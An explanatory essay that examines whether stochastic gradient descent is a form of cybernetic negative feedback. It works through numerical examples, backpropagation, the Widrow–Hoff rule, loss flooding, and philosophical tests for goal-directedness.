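# Stochastic gradient descent as error-correcting feedback on a computed loss

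## What are gradient descent and error-correcting feedback?

Stochastic gradient descent is the standard way of training neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models and image recognisers. A computer scores the network's outputs on a small random sample of data and works out how the score would change if each of the network's internal numbers moved a little. It shifts every number in the direction that should improve the score, then repeats the process with another sample, often many thousands of times. Error-correcting feedback is an older idea from control engineering. A feedback device measures the current state of something, compares it with a target, and acts to shrink the difference, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a house. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, argued that this sort of feedback guides purposeful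 behaviour in both animals and machines. Training looks like a case of it, but whether it is one, and what it would then be steering towards, depends on the details of both ideas.

### Training by gradient descent

A *model* here is a formula with adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. We write the full list of parameters as w. Given an input x, the model computes an output h(x; w). In a neural network, the formula is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by some of the parameters, adds others, and applies a simple nonlinear function before passing the result to the next layer. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, which involved sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, had eight layers and about 60 million parameters, according to *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016). Large language models have thousands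 of times as many parameters.

Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the *loss*. For a single input x with correct answer y, a loss function ℓ gives a number that is small when the model's output is close to y and large when it is not. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next.

The loss is a stand-in for what the designers want. Bottou and colleagues give the example of a program that must decide whether a document is about politics. The designers care how often the program is wrong, but a count of mistakes is hard to minimize by gradient descent because it stays flat while the parameters change a little and then jumps by one. So they replace the count with a smooth function such as log(1 + exp(−hy)), where y is +1 or −1 according to the correct label and h is the program's score for the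 document. This function falls steadily as h moves further to the correct side of zero.

The *gradient* of the loss, written ∇L(w), is the list of its slopes. It has one entry for each parameter, giving how much the loss would change for a small change in that parameter. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the parameters:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

The factor η is the *learning rate*, and it scales the size of the step.

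A model with one parameter illustrates the rule. Let h = wx, and let the only example be x = 2 with the right answer 6, so w should be 3. The loss is half the squared difference, ½(2w − 6)², and its slope is 2(2w − 6). At w = 1 the output is 2, the loss is 8 and the slope is −8. With η = 0.1, the first update moves w to 1.8 and the loss drops to 2.88; the second moves w to 2.28. Each step removes two-fifths of the remaining error. With η = 0.6, the first step moves w to 5.8, further from 3 than it started, and every later step overshoots by more than the one before.

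Training a real network requires millions or billions of slopes at once, and *backpropagation* is the method for computing them. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described it as two passes through the network. The forward pass computes the output from the input, layer by layer. The backward pass starts with the slope of the loss with respect to each output. For the squared-error loss they used, this slope is the actual output minus the desired one. The chain rule of calculus uses these slopes to compute the slopes for the parameters feeding the last layer. It also gives the slope for each unit one layer down, by adding up the effects that the unit has through all its outgoing connections. The same calculation repeats for each layer down to the bottom. Backpropagation only computes ∇L, which the update rule then uses to change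 the parameters.

Their demonstrations were tiny by present standards. One network had to detect whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible rows, the procedure found a solution with only two intermediate units, in which the weights on mirror-image inputs were equal in size and opposite in sign, so the contributions from a symmetrical row cancelled out. The training data specified only the final answer, not what those two units should do.

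### Three things called "the loss"

People use the word "loss" for three different quantities, and the distinction will matter later, although the loss appears in the update rule as a single function, L.

The *expected loss* is the average of ℓ over every pair of input and answer that the world might supply, each weighted by its probability:

L_all(w) = E[ℓ(h(x; w), y)]

This is the one the designers would like to be small, and they cannot compute it, because they do not have the probability distribution. What they have is a collection of n examples. The average over those is the *training-set loss*:

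L_train(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(x_i; w), y_i), summed over all n examples

A program can have a low training-set loss but a high expected loss. Bottou and colleagues describe one that memorises the label of every training document and answers arbitrarily on any other, so its perfect score on the training set doesn't indicate how well it will do on new documents. Engineers therefore hold some data back from training and use it to estimate the expected loss. They often get better results by stopping before the training-set loss has reached its minimum, because the expected loss has already begun to rise.

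For a large dataset even the training-set loss is too expensive to work out at every step. The computer instead draws a *minibatch* B, a small sample of the training examples, and averages over that:

L_B(w) = (1/|B|) Σ ℓ(h(x_i; w), y_i), summed over the examples in B

Only this third quantity, with its gradient, enters the ordinary training step. The word "stochastic" in the method's name refers to the random draw. (Rumelhart and colleagues mentioned the option of updating after every single case, but in their own experiments they added up the gradient over all cases first, so their updates involved no random draw. They also added a fraction of the previous change in each weight to the next one, a device now known as momentum.)

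If the draw is uniform, the minibatch gradient equals the training-set gradient on average. The difference between them on any one step is *gradient noise*. Because of it, two runs with the same starting point, data and learning rate will generally take different paths. The noise and the step size may also favour some solutions over others even when no term in the loss does so, which researchers call implicit regularization. If the dataset is so large that training passes over each example only once, the training-set loss plays almost no role, because the minibatches amount to fresh draws from the world's distribution and their gradients estimate the slope of the expected loss directly.

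### Purpose as negative feedback

During the Second World War, Wiener, a mathematician, and Bigelow, an engineer, tried without success to build an anti-aircraft predictor. The device was supposed to extrapolate an aircraft's track to where it would be when a shell arrived. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as narrowing the gap between a current state and an intended one. The 1943 essay, written with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, generalised this idea to organisms and became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

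Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed studying any object by its inputs and outputs alone, and they classified behaviour through a series of divisions. Behaviour is *active* if the object supplies the energy in its output. It is *passive* if the energy comes from the immediate input, as with a thrown stone, or if the object only steers energy that stays outside it, as a soaring bird does.

Active behaviour is *purposeful* if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. They conceded that "can interpret" is vague, and used examples to clarify it. On this account, a designer's purpose is not enough to make a machine's behaviour purposeful. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its behaviour does not qualify because its hands are not moving towards any final condition.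 The behaviour of a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does qualify.

In *positive* feedback, part of the output returns to the input with the same sign and adds to it, as in some amplifiers, so it doesn't correct errors. In *negative* feedback, the object's behaviour depends on its margin of error, which is its current distance from the goal, and signals from the goal hold back output that would otherwise go past it. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggested that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, but a few lines later it set apart a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback. I think a difference in timing explains the apparent contradiction.

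A frog needs a signal from a fly before it strikes, but the strike is too fast for any later signal to correct it. In true feedback behaviour, signals from the goal keep adjusting the movement as it happens.

Feedback behaviour can be *predictive* or *non-predictive*. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to but shows no sign of predicting where a moving source will go. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is about to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target.

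Rosenblueth and colleagues also described how such control breaks down. If a machine steering towards a moving light swings too far, the light drives it back more strongly and it swings too far the other way. The oscillations grow until it misses the light. They compared this with patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. The one-parameter model with η = 0.6 goes wrong in much the same way.

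They kept the old word *teleology* for behaviour controlled by negative feedback, but dropped the idea that had discredited the word, that a cause can come later than its effect. The torpedo is controlled by a present difference between its state and the state that an observer interprets as its goal. Within a few years, the philosopher Richard Taylor of Brown University had published a reply, *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*.

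### The four parts of a thermostat

The thermostat is the stock example of negative feedback, and Wiener, in *Cybernetics*, his book of 1948, used it to show that a feedback loop can run with no human being in it. If the house is colder than the setting, the apparatus opens the damper or increases the flow of oil; if it is warmer, the apparatus cuts them back. Åström and Murray (2006), in *Feedback Systems*, a control-engineering textbook, describe the general pattern as sensing, comparing with the desired behaviour, computing a correction and carrying it out. For checking whether something is a feedback system, the pattern comes down to four parts:

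1. A **sensed variable**, the quantity that the device measures. Here it is the air temperature.
2. A **reference state**, the value or condition with which the device compares the measurement. Here it is the setting on the dial.
3. A **comparison** of the two, which produces the *error signal*. Here it is the difference in degrees, or just its sign.
4. A **correction**, an action that depends on the error signal and changes the sensed variable so as to reduce the error. Here the furnace goes on or off.

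The loop is closed because the correction changes the temperature, which the device then measures again. Neither a heater on a timer nor a wall thermometer forms such a loop, because the heater doesn't measure the temperature and the thermometer doesn't change it. A heater that ran harder as the room got warmer would form a closed loop, but with the wrong sign, so it would amplify temperature changes instead of correcting them.

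Real thermostats are slightly more complex than this. Åström and Murray point out that furnaces and sensors lag, so a good thermostat shuts the heating off a little before the room reaches the set temperature. This is a small element of prediction, in the sense used in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943).

The reference state is not always as easy to find as a dial. Wiener also discusses the governor of a steam engine, in which two balls on hinged rods swing outwards as the shaft spins faster, and a linkage then closes the steam valve. Gravity or a spring pulls the balls back. The engine settles near a certain speed. The reference for that speed lies in the weights, the spring and the geometry of the linkage, and no component stores it as a number or subtracts anything from it. Engineers still count the governor as negative feedback, so a test for negative feedback that required a separate,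 readable reference would exclude a classic case.

In the direct ancestor of stochastic gradient descent, all four parts are in plain view. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, considered an experimenter who can set some level x, such as a dose, and observe a noisy response y, and who wants the level at which the average response equals a chosen value α. Their rule was

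x_{n+1} = x_n + a_n(α − y_n)

The experimenter raises the level x if the response is below α and lowers it if the response is above. The step sizes a_n shrink roughly as 1/n, slowly enough for x to travel as far as it needs to and fast enough for the noise to average out. Robbins and Monro proved that, under certain conditions, x converges to the right level even if each observation is only a yes or a no. The response is the sensed variable, α is the reference, subtracting the response from α is the comparison, and the change in x is the correction. The gradient descent update w ← w − η∇L(w) also has a measurement and a correction, but it has no reference value like α.

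Natural selection, the other process people often call an optimizer, has no α either, and nothing in it calculates an organism's fitness and compares the result with a target. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, quotes the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for it: individuals differ, different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring are alike in their contribution to later generations. None of these conditions involves a score. *Genes did misalignment first*, an essay comparing AI training with meiosis, contrasts gradient descent, which estimates a slope, with selection, which is only the unequal success of different genotypes. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, sees a smaller difference and holds that selection computes fitness gradients "implicitly and automatically". In training, a computer explicitly evaluates a loss,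 computes its slopes and changes the parameters accordingly. Training therefore resembles the thermostat more than selection does, which raises the question of whether arguments about AI risk that start from evolution apply to training. But a thermostat has a setting as well as a sensor, and it is not obvious what, if anything, corresponds to the setting when a network trains.

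## Where is the error signal in a training step?

The problem arises even in a single update. The one-parameter model wx again has input x = 2 and learning rate η = 0.1, but the right answer is now 3 and w starts at 0.5.

The prediction is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The *residual*, the prediction minus the right answer, is −2. The loss, half the squared residual, is 2. The gradient, the residual times the input, is −4. Subtracting 0.1 × (−4) raises w to 0.9. The prediction is now 1.8, the residual is −1.2 and the loss has fallen to 0.72.

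The residual, the loss or the gradient could each be the counterpart of a thermostat's error signal. Each measures, in some sense, how wrong the model is, and here all three go to zero together as w approaches 1.5. In larger models, they don't always go to zero together.

### Widrow and Hoff's meter

The residual is the natural first choice for the error signal, and one early learning machine displayed it as a voltage on a dial. *Adaptive Switching Circuits* (Widrow and Hoff, 1960) describes this machine, Adaline, a pattern sorter about the size of a lunch pail. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff invented its learning rule soon after Widrow arrived at Stanford in 1959, according to Stanford Magazine's *trailblazer of computers that learn*.

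The operator entered a pattern on a four-by-four array of toggle switches, each of which fed +1 or −1 into the circuit. The circuit multiplied each of the sixteen inputs by an adjustable gain, added the products and a seventeenth gain that acted as a constant, and showed the sum on a meter. Another switch set the desired output and let the operator make the meter show the error, the difference between the desired output and the actual one.

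To train the machine, the operator adjusted all seventeen gains by the same amount, each in the direction that reduced the error. Each adjustment removed one seventeenth of the original error, so after the last one the error for that pattern was zero. The operator then did the same for the next pattern, which usually brought back a small error on the first. Widrow and Hoff wrote that this routine "requires no thought on the part of the operator". In one run they used six patterns, versions of the letters T, G and F, and trained the machine to give readings of +60 for a T, 0 for a G and −60 for an F. They considered the training converged when the errors were small and fluctuated around a stable level, so the gains never completely stopped changing.

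In symbols, with d for the desired output, s for the actual one and e = d − s, the rule is

w_i ← w_i + η e x_i

This update is gradient descent on ½e² for a single example, because the slope of ½e² with respect to w_i is −e x_i. The slope can be computed from the error and the input, so nobody has to measure it. Every input is +1 or −1, so a learning rate of 1/17 changes the sum by exactly e, which removes the whole error in one step. Engineers call this the least-mean-squares or Widrow–Hoff rule. Widrow and Lehr (1990), in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, mention high-speed modems and echo cancellers for long-distance calls among the rule's commercial uses.

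Adaline has all four parts of a thermostat. The circuit's output is the sensed variable, the desired output is the reference, the meter shows the result of comparing them, and a person makes the correction by turning knobs. This makes the error signal easy to locate, but not every training procedure is arranged this way.

But Widrow and Hoff also used "error signal" for something else in the same report. For filters that predict the next value of a signal from a weighted sum of its past values, they proposed measuring the mean squared error over many samples and adjusting the weights to minimize it. They called the part that predicts the "worker" and the part that adjusts it the "boss". The worker's error is a residual, but in the boss's loop, they wrote, the error signal "in the feedback control sense" is the gradient of the mean squared error.

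### Errors for units that have no target

Adaline had one layer of adjustable gains, and the operator knew what its output should be. In a deeper network, nobody supplies a desired output for the units in the middle, so an individual unit often has no error signal directly available. Widrow and Lehr identify this as the obstacle to training such networks. Widrow's laboratory tried to find learning rules for several adaptive layers, failed, and turned to signal processing for about twenty years. The method it lacked was backpropagation. According to Widrow and Lehr, Paul Werbos developed backpropagation in 1971, Parker rediscovered it in 1982, and it remained little known until Rumelhart and colleagues found it again and explained it clearly.

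Backpropagation starts from an error at the output. In a classifier or a language model, that error takes a very simple form. The network computes a score z_i for each possible answer, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With c for the correct answer, the usual negative-logarithm loss, known as *cross-entropy*, becomes

L = −log p_c = −z_c + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

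The slope of the second term with respect to z_i is p_i. The first term contributes −1 if i is the correct answer and nothing otherwise. If y is a list with a 1 in the correct place and zeros everywhere else, then

∂L/∂z = p − y

Suppose a network gives three categories the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second category is correct. The output error is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) − (0, 1, 0) = (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). A descent step on the scores would raise the second, lower the first by nearly as much, and lower the third slightly. The logarithm in the loss undoes the exponential in the softmax, so the error is the actual value minus the desired one, much like Adaline's error with the sign reversed.

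Now put a layer of hidden units underneath. The input x passes through weights W₁ to give a = W₁x. Each hidden unit applies a nonlinear function φ, giving h = φ(a), and the scores are z = W₂h, leaving out any added constants. The chain rule carries the error down in this order:

- error at the scores: δ₂ = p − y
- gradient for the upper weights: δ₂hᵀ
- error at the hidden units: δ₁ = φ′(a) ⊙ (W₂ᵀδ₂), where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry
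- gradient for the lower weights: δ₁xᵀ

Suppose a hidden unit outputs 0.5 and feeds the three scores through weights of 1, −1 and 0. The gradient for the second weight is −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4, so with η = 0.1 the weight rises from −1 to −0.96. The error that reaches the unit from above is 1 × 0.7 + (−1) × (−0.8) + 0 × 0.1 = 1.5. It is positive because the unit raises the score of a wrong category and lowers the score of the right one, so the loss would fall if the unit's output fell. If φ is the common function that passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, its slope here is 1, because the unit's output is positive. For an input of 2, the gradient of the weight into the unit is then 1.5 × 1 × 2 = 3, and the update lowers that weight by 0.3.

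The number 1.5 is the rate at which the loss would change with h. Unlike the (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) that produced it, it isn't the difference between an actual output and a desired one, because no one has specified what the hidden unit should output. If the hidden unit had been in the flat part of φ, its slope would have been zero, and none of the weights feeding it would have moved for this example, even if the network's output was badly wrong. "Error" in the literal sense of a mismatch exists only at the output layer, and backpropagation passes sensitivities to the layers below it.

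### Three references

We can distinguish the residual, the loss and the gradient by looking at a case where perfect prediction is impossible. Suppose that in some body of text a phrase comes before "tea" 60 per cent of the time and before "coffee" the other 40 per cent, and the context doesn't help predict which. The best a language model can do is give "tea" a probability of 0.6 and "coffee" 0.4.

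With those probabilities, p − y is (−0.4, 0.4) when the next word is "tea" and (0.6, −0.6) when it is "coffee", so the residual is not zero on any example. The average loss is −0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.4, or about 0.67, which is the lowest any predictor can reach. But the residuals average to zero, since 0.6 × (−0.4) + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0, so the gradient over the whole body of text is zero. Of the three candidates, only the gradient is zero when the model is as good as it can be.

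The residual has the clearest reference, the label, which somebody supplied or which came with the data. The computer subtracts it explicitly. But there are many labels and only one set of parameters. A furnace wired to thermostats in several rooms, each set to a different temperature, would settle where the signals for more and less heat balanced, and most of the rooms would be at the wrong temperature. Similarly, training settles where the residuals, each weighted by its effect on the parameters, cancel out. Each label acts as a reference for its own example's contribution to the parameter update, but training as a whole need not bring any residual to zero.

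Zero is a sensible reference for the loss if the model can fit every example exactly. For text, the appropriate reference is the *entropy* of the text, the unpredictability that would remain for an ideal predictor, which was 0.67 in the tea and coffee example. Nobody knows the exact entropy of natural language, but language models can train without comparing the loss to it because plain gradient descent does not use the value of the loss.

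If we add 100 to the loss in the example at the start of the section, the loss goes from 102 to 100.72, but the slope is still −4 and w still moves to 0.9. The same holds for every later step and for a network of any size, since the derivative of a constant is zero. (Multiplying the loss by a constant does change the step. In plain descent it has the same effect as multiplying η by that constant.) Training programs compute the loss, and engineers watch it closely, but the backward pass starts from the slope of the loss with respect to itself, which is always 1. A programmer could delete the line that takes the logarithm, start the backward pass from p − y, and get the same trained network. In some reinforcement-learning methods, the loss is computed only to produce the right gradient, and its value means little.

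Widrow and Hoff proposed to estimate each slope by measuring the mean squared error at two settings of a gain and subtracting one from the other. This uses the value of the loss, but only as a difference between two readings, so a constant added to the loss would cancel.

Engineers often add a slower loop around training that does use the value of the loss. The particle-physics study *Higher-order effects in amplitude-assisted polarisation extraction with machine-learning techniques* (2026) stopped training once the loss on held-back data had gone 35 passes through the data without falling, and halved the learning rate when progress stalled. After one such cut, at the fourteenth pass, the loss fell on both the training data and the held-back data. This is feedback on the loss, but it compares the loss with its own earlier values rather than with a target level.

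The remaining candidate for the error signal is the gradient, with zero as its reference. The update is proportional to the gradient, so the parameters stop changing when it reaches zero. Nobody sets this reference, and no line of code subtracts it. Similarly, the reference speed of a steam engine with a governor is built into the device.

Bringing the gradient to zero is a weaker result than bringing the loss to its minimum. *A Passivity-Based Analysis of First-Order Momentum-Based Methods* (Moalemi and Forbes, 2026) illustrates this with the function x²/(x² + 1). Its only stationary point is a minimum at x = 0, and it flattens out towards 1 as x gets large in either direction. At x = 10 the loss is 0.99, close to that limit, but the slope is only about 0.002. If the gradient is the error signal, the error at that point is almost zero.

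### Gradient descent as a feedback diagram

Control engineers have a standard way of drawing all this. Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *A Backstepping Framework for Unconstrained Accelerated Optimization Algorithms*, split gradient descent into two boxes. One takes in the current parameters w and puts out u = −∇L(w). The other is an *integrator*, which adds its input to a running total and holds the total until more input comes:

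w ← w + ηu

Each box's output is the other's input, so the loop is closed. The minus sign makes the feedback negative. When w was 0.5, below the best value of 1.5, the slope was negative, so u was positive and w rose. If w had been above 1.5, it would have fallen.

The loop can rest only at a stationary point because it contains an integrator. A heater whose output is proportional to how far the room is below the set temperature needs a gap to give any heat, so on a cold day the room settles a little below the setting. An integrator needs no gap, because it holds its last value when its input is zero and keeps moving otherwise. Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers*, use this property to steer physical systems such as electricity grids towards the operating state that minimises a cost. The loop still settles at a stationary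 point of the cost when a constant disturbance of unknown size is added to the measured output. They list the elimination of external set-points among the reasons for building such systems. An engineer specifies a cost and doesn't have to work out in advance which state minimises it.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tannenbaum's Gain-Margin Optimization Meets Polyak's Heavy-Ball Algorithm*, include a reference signal in the feedback loop. They define the error as x* − x (w* − w in this report's notation), where x is the list of parameters and x* is the list that minimises the loss. Gradient descent then becomes a tracking problem, in which the parameters follow a constant signal of unknown size.

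In the one-parameter example, w* is 1.5, so the error starts at 1 and drops to 0.6 after one step. The gradient is −4 times the error, and each update multiplies the error by 1 − 4η. For a general quadratic loss with curvature λ, the factor is 1 − ηλ. The error shrinks to zero if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires η to be less than 2/λ. Wu and colleagues show that with many parameters and a quadratic loss, the system splits into independent loops, one for each principal direction of curvature, and the same algorithm has to stabilise all of them.

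Treating descent as feedback also gives a way to derive a known result about the *heavy-ball method*, Boris Polyak's version of descent with momentum. Let κ be the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. The best possible shrinkage factor per step, (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1), follows from an older problem in control theory, that of finding the controller that tolerates the widest range of gains. When κ is 100, the error eventually shrinks to about 82 per cent of its size at each step, compared with 98 per cent for plain descent with its best constant learning rate.

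The error w* − w appears in the proof but not in the program. To compute it, the program would need w*, which would make training unnecessary. Widrow and Hoff had already noted this difference between a descent procedure and its feedback model. In the real process, they wrote, someone measures the derivative physically, whereas the model forms it as a quantity proportional to the distance from the minimum. For a quadratic in one dimension, the two are interchangeable. In several dimensions, the gradient generally points to one side of w*, and in a neural network it may give very little information about where the nearest good minimum is.

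Wu and colleagues also point out that the reference signal w* can be removed from the diagram. Their loop responds to w* exactly as it would respond to a suitable starting state with no external signal, so an analyst can use that starting state instead and still predict the same sequence of parameters. An analyst could also remove a thermostat's set point from a diagram by measuring temperature relative to it, but the thermostat would still have a dial, and turning it would still change the temperature of the house. The closest thing to a dial in training is the data. Changing the label in the example from 3 to 5 moves w* from 1.5 to 2.5.

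Losses with more than one minimum, such as neural-network losses, pose a further difficulty. The convergence result of Wu and colleagues assumes a single stationary point. Hauswirth and colleagues simulated a gradient controller on a cost function with two equally good minima, at −1 and 1. The controller acted through a physical system that lagged behind its instructions. From the same starting state, it reached one minimum or the other, or diverged, depending on the gain. In such a case, an analyst must see where the process ends before writing down w* − w. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by regulating the gradient itself, with zero as its target, and they do not require the parameters to approach any particular minimiser.

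Diagrams of the loop differ in which part they label the controller. Chen and colleagues treat the gradient computation as the controller and the integrator as the system it controls. Moalemi and Forbes treat the update rule as the controller and the gradient as part of the system being controlled. The parameters follow the same path either way, so the equations establish that there is negative feedback but not which part is the controller. The diagram alone also doesn't establish whether such a loop is goal-directed.

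### Giving the loss a set-point

It is possible to train a network with a target value for its loss. The method is called *flooding*, and Holland and Nakatani (2023), in *Soft ascent-descent as a stable and flexible alternative to flooding*, trace it to a 2020 paper by Ishida and colleagues. Its purpose is to stop a network from fitting its training examples too closely. The engineer chooses a flood level b and replaces the loss L with

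|L − b| + b

Above b this is the ordinary loss. Below b it rises as L falls, so its slope has the opposite sign. The update becomes

w ← w − η sign(L − b) ∇L(w)

The computer performs gradient descent when the loss is above the threshold b and gradient ascent when it is below. In practice, it usually compares b with the loss on the current minibatch.

With the flood level b set to 0.5, the one-parameter example starts as before, and the loss falls from 2 to 0.72 to 0.26. It is now below b, so the next step goes uphill, to 0.51. The following values are 0.18, 0.36 and 0.70, and the loss keeps bouncing around 0.5. This is very close to a simple thermostat. The sensed variable is L, the chosen reference is b, and the step goes downhill or uphill depending only on the sign of L − b. Adding a constant to the loss now changes the training. If the loss were larger by 1 and b stayed at 0.5, the loss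 would never reach the flood level and training would be ordinary descent.

The candidates for "the error" now conflict. At L = b the loss is exactly on target, but the gradient of L is generally not zero and the parameters have no reason to stay put. If they keep crossing the flood level, a descent step followed by an ascent step almost cancels out. What remains, for a small η, is

w ← w − ½η² ∇‖∇L(w)‖²

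which is a small step towards parameters where the loss has a gentler slope. Holland and Nakatani connect this with methods that deliberately seek out flat regions of the loss, where networks often do better on new data. So flooding regulates the level of the loss and, as a side effect, reduces its slope.

Flooding improved accuracy on new data in a number of classification tasks, but the target loss, b, is awkward to choose. Engineers usually try several values and keep the one that works best on held-back data. The method also controls only the average loss of a minibatch. If half the examples have a loss of 0 and half have a loss of 1, the average is exactly on target at b = 0.5, although the network has memorised half of them and is failing on the rest.

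Most of the later work has tried to fix this. *iFlood* (Xie and colleagues, 2022) applies the flood level to each example separately, so well-fitted and poorly fitted examples push the parameters in opposite directions. *AdaFlood* (Bae, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) gives each example its own level based on its difficulty, as estimated by an auxiliary model. Holland and Nakatani keep a single level but replace the abrupt change of sign with a smooth one, so examples close to the level have little effect. In their tests, this matched flooding's accuracy and kept the loss on new data much closer to the loss on the training data. *Class-wise Flooding Regularization for Imbalanced Image Classification* (2025) adapts the idea to image collections in which some categories have far more images than others.

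Flooding seems to have remained a specialist technique, used mostly for classifiers. Language-model developers face a related problem when they run short of text and train on the same documents repeatedly, but recent studies favour other remedies, which do not set a target level for the loss. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that, in networks made up of many specialised subnetworks, randomly switching off units or masking outputs during training greatly reduced the harm from repetition. Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, had little effect. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), by contrast, found that much stronger weight decay than usual helped substantially in models of up to 664 million parameters trained on 100 million distinct tokens (words or pieces of words). The two results may differ because of the type of network or the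 strength of the decay.

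## Does gradient descent pass the tests for goal-directed feedback?

A torpedo that homes in on a ship does four things an observer can check. It detects a signal from the ship, such as engine noise. It corrects its course when it drifts and when a wave knocks it aside, and it follows the ship if the ship changes course. Rosenblueth and colleagues considered the signal essential because without one at some point, nothing would direct the behaviour to the goal. We can check gradient descent for the same four behaviours, starting with an eight-line program.

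### Descending to the square root of two

The program comes from AI researcher Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization*. It finds √2 by descending the loss (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2. The slope is 4x(x² − 2). At x = 1 the slope is −4, so x rises. With a learning rate of 0.05, the estimates run 1, 1.2, 1.334, 1.393, 1.410, 1.413, approaching 1.4142. Above √2 the slope is positive and x falls, so the program corrects deviations on both sides.

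Flint then imagines someone stopping the program halfway and overwriting x. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after that, but this one keeps moving toward the right answer. If the new value is 2, for example, the next estimate is 1.2. The program stores no state except x, so overwriting x has the same effect as starting from the new value. For plain gradient descent, recovering from a disturbance and succeeding from a different starting point are therefore the same test.

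It fails that test from many starting points. If someone overwrites x with −1, the estimates mirror the original run and go to −√2. If the new value is 0, the slope is zero, so the program stops and returns 0 as the square root of two, although the loss there is 4. With Flint's learning rate of 0.001, the first step from x = 20 lands on −11.84, and the process then settles at −√2. From anything above about 22.4, each step overshoots by more than the last until the numbers are too big for the computer. The essay is therefore wrong to count every number the computer can represent as a workable starting point.

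Whether −√2 counts as a failure depends on the target, and nothing in the program favours one root over the other. The loss is zero at both roots, so the program has recovered perfectly if the target is zero loss. But a square-root function should return the positive root, and if that is the target, −1 lies outside the basin from which the program can reach it.

The signal is also hard to identify. No signal passes from √2 to the program, which has only the number 2 and its current estimate. In ordinary training, the labels come closer to being a signal from a goal, but no signal comes from the best setting of the parameters. Taylor's paraphrase of negative feedback, in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on it to oppose whatever it is doing, needs no such signal. Gradient descent fits this description only part of the time. When x is between about 0.82 and √2, each step makes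 the slope gentler and the next step smaller, but when x is between 0 and 0.82, each step makes the slope steeper, so the movement reinforces itself. In both ranges, x gets closer to √2.

The program is easy to redirect. Changing the 2 in the slope formula to a 3 makes x converge to √3, but making the same change in the line that calculates the loss has no effect on x, because plain descent doesn't use the loss value.

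### Robustness, duality and retargetability

*The ground of optimization* defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from a broad set of configurations, its *basin of attraction*, into a smaller target set, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. The definition applies to a whole physical system, which for the √2 program includes the computer as well as the number x. Flint uses three properties to compare such systems.

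*Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance the system can withstand, and how severe they can be, before it stops tending towards the target. The √2 program is robust to changes in x but very fragile to changes in its code. *Duality* is how clearly we can separate the part that optimizes from the part it optimizes. The program divides clearly into its code, which does the optimizing, and x. A tree also grows towards a small set of forms and recovers from losing a branch, but it has no separate part that optimizes the rest.

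*Retargetability* is whether a tiny physical change can give the system a different target while leaving it equally robust. Changing one digit in the program does this, and so does changing the minus sign in the update to a plus. With the plus sign, x climbs the loss and, if it starts at 1, settles at 0. Retargeting a tree this way would require editing the DNA in all its cells at once.

### The ball in the valley

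A ball released on the side of a valley also ends up at the bottom, and returns there after a push. Flint accepts that the ball and valley form an optimizing system, though a weak one. The philosopher Mark Bedau thinks examples like this are grounds for rejecting the whole approach. His *Goal-directed systems and the good* describes the cybernetic tradition as looking for systems that can reach a state by different routes and that adjust when something threatens to keep them from it. A marble in a bowl does both, but hardly anyone thinks it has a goal.

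The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to exclude the marble by adding conditions. One required at least two independent variables to govern the system. Bedau answered with a pendulum on a rubber band, whose length changes with the local temperature. Requiring two independent restoring forces also fails, because both gravity and magnetism bring back a steel pendulum hung above a magnet. Nagel later proposed that the balance between disturbance and correction must come from how the system is put together. A steam engine unhooked from its governor, for instance, can run at any speed whatever the position of the governor's arms. Bedau replied that a marble also stops returning to the centre if someone shatters the bowl.

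The objection applies especially to training, because the mathematics of gradient descent is nearly the same as that of a rolling ball. With very small steps, gradient descent follows the path a ball would take down the same surface through thick syrup. Polyak's heavy-ball method adds the ball's inertia. A test based only on the path therefore cannot count gradient descent as goal-directed and exclude the ball.

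But the mechanisms differ, because training measures and corrects in separate operations. A computer can calculate the gradient without applying it, or apply it with the opposite sign, and each operation still works when someone disconnects it from the other. In the bowl, the slope moves the marble directly, with no separate measurement to disconnect. Shattering the bowl destroys the slope along with the correction, so Bedau's reply to Nagel doesn't remove this difference. I think this difference in mechanism is a good reason to count training as feedback and to exclude the marble's motion, but it doesn't establish that training has a goal.

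The difference in energy source is less helpful for telling gradient descent apart from the ball. The ball gets its energy from its height, while the computer draws power from the mains whichever way the parameters move. The 1943 essay limited purpose to active behaviour, in which the object supplies the energy, and this would exclude the ball. But Rosenblueth and Wiener dropped that restriction in a 1950 paper, which allowed for passive purposeful behaviour such as the movement of a compass needle.

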